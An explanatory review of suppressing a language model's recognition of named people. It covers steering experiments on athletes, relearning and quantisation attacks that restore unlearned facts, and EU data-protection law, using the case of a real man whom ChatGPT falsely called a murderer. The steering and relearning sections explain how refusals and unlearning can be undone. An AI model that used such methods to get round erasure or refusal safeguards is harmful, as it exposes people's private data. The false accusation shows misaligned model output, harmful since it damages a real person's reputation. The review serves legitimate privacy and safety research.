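| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals when steered towards "familiar" |
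|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | 0% |

Each group had only 42 names, so the true refusal rate could still be as high as 8 percent in a group with no observed refusals. The edit that removed the refusals was a third as strong as the one that made the model refuse for every well-known athlete. Brzezinka concludes that steering can suppress refusals as easily as it can induce them, so a refusal policy offers little protection against someone who can change the model's activations.

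Comparing refused and answered questions about unfamiliar names revealed a second direction in a later layer. Pushing against this direction cut refusals on those names from 73 to 36 percent, while pushing along it added only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect on well-known names.

The model had little or no information about the obscure and invented athletes, so once it stopped refusing, it produced made-up biographies. Steering towards "familiar" might bring back correct answers about a suppressed celebrity if the facts were still in the weights, but Brzezinka did not test this by suppressing a person and then trying to reverse it. The steering test also covers only one model and one profession.

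### Training on some facts to recover others

Much of the later work on relearning builds on a test from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed Jordan's birthplace only if the edited weights would look the same, apart from the usual randomness of training, had he been born in Boston instead of Brooklyn.

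Nobody can check this directly, so they estimated it. They divided the facts that a model was meant to forget into two groups, trained the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. They chose facts that don't reveal one another, so that a correct answer in the second group had to come from what was left in the model. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

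The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from the model's original training and covered exam subjects, hazardous knowledge and the years of historical events, not the lives of particular people. All three unlearning methods had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

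The result was different when Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for made-up names and then removed them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. That is close to complete removal, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on recently taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is, which is a reason to be cautious about the many results on invented authors.

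One of Deeb and Roger's experiments closely resembles recognition suppression. They taught the model the invented birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the upper half. Unlearning could therefore only hide the facts, which remained in the lower layers. The model also had to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the years it had to hide fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent. Suppressing recognition with an edit to the middle layers, without changing how earlier layers gather facts, could be just as easy to reverse, though Deeb and Roger are unsure how well results from their artificial setup apply to natural ones.

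### Relearning facts about real people

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested the relearning of facts about real people from RWKU in three models with about 8 to 16 billion parameters. They stopped each unlearning method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. Then they fine-tuned the model on further material about the same people and measured the probability it gave to answers absent from that material.

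After relearning, their own method still reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five common methods, across all five topics and three models they tested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the other methods' effect relearning undid. On hazardous biology, at least, two of them had barely suppressed the answers even before relearning, because the limit on side effects was so tight.

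Sondej and colleagues base their explanation on the directions in which internal states vary most on the text to be forgotten. These directions mostly reflect content shared with ordinary text, and a fine-tuning attack changes the weights heavily along them. In tests on biology with Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions accounted for 33 to 41 percent of the change within the analysed directions under the common methods, but only about 6 percent under *RepSelect*. Every known name shares a known–unknown direction, so if the same explanation holds for recognition, suppressing that direction would be easy to reverse. An edit along a good person signature might last longer, but neither prediction has been tested.

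Fine-tuning can also bring back facts when the new text has nothing to do with the person. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, reported that closely related text brought back the most. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated its tests, including one on Llama 3 8B with 1,702 questions about 200 famous people. They noticed that the sets of related text were larger and so gave the model more training. With equal training, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. Moderately related text, which was about car brands in the famous people test, often did nearly as well as closely related text.

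These scores measure how closely a reply matches the original model's wording, and Yoon and colleagues report the best score from any point in training. Some of the increase may therefore come from a damaged model returning to normal sentences, not from recovered facts. This explanation is more likely because, in a test on Harry Potter trivia, placeholder Latin worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

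Their test on invented authors is cleaner. They made the model unlearn the full names of ten authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about other facts on those ten authors, and the second asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored far more of the forgotten names, although it never mentioned the ten authors. A model that had never learned about the ten recovered none of their names from either set, so the restored names must have come from information that unlearning left in the model.

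Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers more than the names themselves. Training the models on the same phrasing with other authors restored both the phrasing and the names. Rewording the questions before unlearning largely prevented this. The researchers also found that models trained to refuse were much more vulnerable to this recovery than unlearned models. This is a concern for ERUF, because its training rewards refusals over factual answers. If the same effect applied to Jordan, a sports company could accidentally restore a model's ability to give his birthplace by fine-tuning it on questions about where other players were born.

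Other results suggest that facts don't always return. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics and then retrained the model on two of them. The model answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 (15 percent) after 1,000. With a rival method designed to prevent relearning, accuracy rose to 58 percent in the paper's tests. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining on the forgotten examples themselves recovers far more than retraining on indirect substitutes. It also found that some training settings recover nothing, whichever unlearning method was used, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

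### Compressing the weights

A model can also lose its suppression without any training. Many people run open models in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of a few values (quantisation). *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. With N bits per weight, the gap between neighbouring values is

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(N−1).

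If the largest weight is 0.8, the step between rounded values is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5 at 4 bits, so the change disappears, but they remain different at 8 bits. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect other knowledge, so rounding can erase those changes.

How much 4-bit rounding undoes unlearning varies a great deal between methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested models that had unlearned text from books. After rounding, the score for reproducing that text rose from 0 to 71.3 with a method called SimNPO, compared with 94.0 for the original model at the same precision. The score fell slightly with another method, RMU. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a score of 34.1 on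 news text for a version of NPO after rounding, almost the same as the original model's 34.2.

In tests on invented authors, *DurableUn* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding exposed forgotten answers but 8-bit rounding did not. The most effective forgetting method before rounding also had the largest relative rebound, but its score rose only from 0.008 to about 0.15, a factor of 18.9.

Methods that redirect internal states, which are the most similar to recognition suppression, seem to resist rounding better. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), the paper on *LUNAR*, reports that 8-bit rounding had no effect. At 4 bits, a little forgotten information returned in Llama 2, none returned in Gemma, and forgetting increased in Qwen 2. *KUDA* (2026), another method that changes internal states, showed no consistent recovery of forgotten information at either precision.

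A run-time edit should mostly survive compression, because the operator adds the vector separately from the weights. It is less clear whether edits to the weights themselves would survive. Mahmood and colleagues tested ERUF only on 4-bit models, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer merged the adapter into full-precision weights and someone else compressed the result.

### ERUF's second round

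In their repeated-request experiment, Mahmood and colleagues trained a model further after it had forgotten real people, but only to make it forget more of them. Before the first round of training, Llama 3.1 8B named the ten celebrities in 80 percent of its replies. After the first round it named none of the first five, and after the second it named none of the ten.

The second round also rewarded the model for refusing questions about celebrities, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the first. It shows that a developer can handle a second request without undoing the first, but it doesn't test training that pushes the other way. Because there were apparently only six prompts per person, the zeros are consistent with a true naming rate of up to about 10 percent in each group of five. Mahmood and colleagues say that determined fine-tuning may recover more information, and they don't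 claim complete deletion.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have suppressed recognition of a real person, trained the model further, and checked which facts came back. The people would have to be ones the original model knows well, with perhaps 40 facts each that it gets right in several wordings. The researcher would suppress recognition in the weights and then train separate copies of the edited model on different material:

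- unrelated text
- questions in the same form about other people
- a few facts about the suppressed person

The test would use only facts that are not in the training material and can't be inferred from it. For example, learning that Jordan played for the Bulls makes it easier to guess that he lived in Chicago, but it doesn't reveal his birthplace.

Two comparisons would help to interpret the scores. The unedited model, after the same training, shows the best result that the edited one could be expected to reach. Real people whom the model never knew, with equivalent training, show how much it can guess. The share of knowledge that returns is then

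recovery = (edited − unknown) ÷ (unedited − unknown),

where each term is accuracy on the test facts. If the edited model scores 60 percent, the unedited one 90 and the unknown people 15, recovery is 45 ÷ 75, or 60 percent. The researcher should try several training settings, choose the best using a separate set of facts, and repeat the test after 4-bit rounding.

Recording the recognition signal during training would also help. If the known-entity latents became active again just before the facts returned, that would suggest the edit had only blocked access to the facts. If the facts returned while the signal still marked the name as unknown, the model would have learned to recall them by a route that bypasses the edit. A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger point out, each fact could be hidden in a different place, and retraining on some might leave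 the others hidden.

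## Would suppression satisfy a request to erase personal data?

Suppression alone would probably not satisfy an erasure request under current EU law. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on the technique, so any answer has to apply general rules to how it works.

Anna Berg, an invented example, is a teacher in Germany and not a public figure. She asks a hosted chat model about herself, and it correctly names her school and an illness she once described on a public forum. She asks the company behind the model to erase both facts. The company suppresses the model's recognition of her name, and the model now replies that it has no information about her.

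The edit may work less well than assumed here. The experiments on known names used athletes, musicians and other people or things with public records, and a model may have only a weak recognition signal for someone like Berg.

### What the law requires

Berg's request falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 gives her a right to have her data erased "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data, if it processed them unlawfully, or if she objects to the processing.

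Berg's best route is probably to object to the company's use of her data. AI companies often justify training on web text by claiming a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. If she objects, the company has to stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

The right to erasure also has exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Freedom of expression and information would often justify keeping information about a minister's finances, but would be much harder to use for a teacher's illness.

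Article 5 also requires a company to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. The company must be able to show that it complies, so merely telling Berg that her data are gone would not be enough.

Those rules are binding law, but neither article mentions a language model's weights, so the company could argue that its model contains no personal data.

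### When a model contains personal data

The main official guidance on that argument is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators. The opinion guides those regulators but isn't legislation, and they still have to judge each model separately.

The Board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though no single parameter is a readable record. In the Board's view, a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

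- someone extracts personal data directly from the model
- someone obtains personal data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to

The Board calls a low enough likelihood "insignificant". Regulators should consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with the time, cost and technology involved.

Suppression offers little protection against direct extraction. If the company suppresses the features for Berg's name while the model runs, the weights still hold whatever they held before. The EDPB counts deducing data from the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface, as extraction, which seems to cover probes and trained decoders. It also notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries without making direct extraction any harder.

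Repeated queries can also expose the data, even if leaks are rare. Suppose the edited model still names Berg's school in 1 percent of its replies to a question. If the replies are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing the right answer at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the other replies are refusals, the right answer will be easy to spot.

The anonymity test covers the whole model, so a model that could still describe other people would not be anonymous even if Berg were perfectly erased. For her request, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can still extract her data. The Board did not set a separate test for that, but it is natural to infer that its two likelihoods can be applied to one person. On that reading, the company has hidden Berg's data but not erased them.

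The company could reasonably reply that only means people are *reasonably likely* to use should count. If the weights never leave its servers, outsiders can't train a probe on them, and its employees have little reason to look for a teacher's illness. The Board accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a publicly available one. A hosted chatbot falls in between, because the public can query it but can't inspect it. However, the company's own means also count, and it can restore the old behaviour by switching off one edit. Its argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the edit.

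Suppression could also help the company justify keeping Berg's data. The Board lists safeguards that can help a company's legitimate interest outweigh a person's rights, including output filters and later training that attempts to "remove or suppress personal data". But it warns companies not to confuse these safeguards with measures the law already requires. The company could argue that, with suppression in place, its interest outweighs Berg's objection and it has no duty to erase. It would then be claiming a right to keep her data, so it should not tell her that it has deleted them.

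### When the model invents facts instead

The edit might also make the model name the wrong school and add a false criminal conviction. The reply would still be about an identifiable person, and the EDPB recognises that personal data from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. The company would then have an accuracy problem under Article 5 and might still have the erasure problem.

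ChatGPT gave false information about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim in Norway, without any suppression. When he asked it who he was, it falsely replied that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). The same reply correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children (Euronews, 2025), which would have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

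The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in March 2025. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). When TechCrunch (2025) asked about him, ChatGPT replied once that it couldn't find any information and another time that he was a musician and songwriter.

An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. One of noyb's lawyers has since argued that companies can't just "hide" false information. If regulators agreed, neither blocking prompts nor suppressing recognition would be enough, because both hide the information without removing it. But noyb is a campaign group arguing one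 side of an open dispute, and no regulator appears to have published a decision on either complaint by December 2026.

It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to erase in Holmen's case. A model may store a wrong date of birth because it appeared in the training text, but the murder story may never have been stored if the model put it together while answering. Deleting data about Holmen would not stop a model from inventing another story and might make that more likely, so reliable refusals would help him more. Suppression that leads to a clean refusal therefore has a stronger case under the accuracy principle than as a form of erasure, though noyb's objection would still apply to any false facts that remain in the weights.

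### Changes that EU lawmakers are considering

A proposed amendment to the GDPR comes closer to accepting suppression. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendment covers sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in AI models despite a company's efforts to avoid them.

Under the wording quoted by the dentists' association CED (2026), a company that finds such data in a model must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead protect the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is re-engineering the model. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported a similar fallback in a revised draft from the Council, which represents the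 member states.

If this became law, the company could argue that suppressing the information about Berg's illness is enough. It would have to show that removal was disproportionate and that the suppression also worked on indirect questions. Publishing the weights would be hard to reconcile with keeping the data from third parties. Her school is not sensitive data, so the fallback would not cover it. The amendment would also change Article 9 rather than Article 17, so it might not limit a separate request for erasure.

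Another proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have helped a company argue that facts it no longer links to Berg's name are not her personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states kept the existing definition when they agreed their position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

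The same position would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that companies could rely on a legitimate interest, while people would keep their right to object. In *AI*, a statement from the same week, noyb says that companies' interests would generally override people's rights and that the right to object would add nothing new. On either reading, Berg would probably have to rely more on her objection and less on a claim that the training was unlawful.

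None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can only begin after that.

### Filters, edits and retraining

The simplest of the company's other options is a name filter, a program that checks the prompt or the reply for "Anna Berg" and blocks the answer if it finds a match. The filter doesn't change the model, but it stops most invented claims about her because it blocks replies containing her name whether they are true or false. It can also catch a case that recognition suppression misses. If a user asks which teacher at the school had a certain illness, the prompt contains no name for suppression to act on, but an output filter can block a reply that names her.

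However, a name filter affects everyone who shares the name, and a visible error can attract attention to the person the filter protects. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Editing individual facts is better suited to corrections. If a model gives the wrong date of birth, the company can try to change the model's weights so that it gives the right one, which neither a filter nor suppression can do. Listing every fact is less of a problem for Berg than for a celebrity because her list has only two entries, but the company could still miss facts she never found.

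Of these remedies, only retraining without any text about Berg would clearly remove her data from the weights. That is too expensive to do for a single request, but companies train new models regularly, so the company could use a filter or suppression now and leave her data out of the next training run. Even then, the new model could produce false claims about her, as ChatGPT did about Holmen, and a chatbot with web search could still find her forum post.

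The table compares these remedies for a request like Berg's. The entries are inferences from how each method works and from the tests on other names.

| Remedy | What the user sees | What stays in the model | Who can undo it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | An error or a fixed refusal | Everything | The operator | People with the same name |
| Suppression while the model runs | A refusal or invented facts | All stored facts | The operator, or anyone with the original weights | Mainly people with the same name |
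| Suppression trained into the weights | A refusal, invented facts or some right answers | Probably many of the facts, some weakened | Anyone who has the original weights or can train the model further | People the model represents similarly, and sometimes unrelated tasks |
| Editing individual facts | A corrected answer or a refusal | Facts not on the list, and perhaps traces of those on it | Anyone who has the original weights or can train the model further | People connected to the edited facts |
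| Retraining without the data | A refusal or invented facts | Nothing from the removed text | Anyone who trains it on the data again | Few people, if only her data are missing |

### Quick protection and quiet censorship

Suppression has the advantage of speed. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it. For him, and for Berg if her pupils' parents use the chatbot, most of the harm comes from what other people read. A company that takes a day to stop its hosted service from discussing Berg helps her more than one that promises deletion in next year's model. It should still tell her whether it has used suppression or deletion.

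The same technique could hide people whom the public has good reason to ask about. A government could press a company to make its model treat an opposition leader as unknown, or a businessman could request the same for himself to hide his fraud conviction. The steering tests on famous athletes suggest this is technically possible for at least some well-known names. In Europe, the exception for freedom of expression would give companies a reason to refuse many such requests, but it offers little protection if a company agrees in private and nobody finds out.

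Recognition suppression would be harder to notice than a filter. Users saw at once that something was wrong when a filter blocked the name "David Mayer", but a model that says it has no information about a politician just seems to lack the information. If the company told users when it withheld information about someone, it would expose political censorship, but it would also tell any parent who asked about Berg that Berg has something to hide. The company could compromise by openly labeling suppressed public figures and letting an independent auditor check the list of private individuals. The auditor would also need to test the model, because a company that wanted to hide someone could leave that person off the list.
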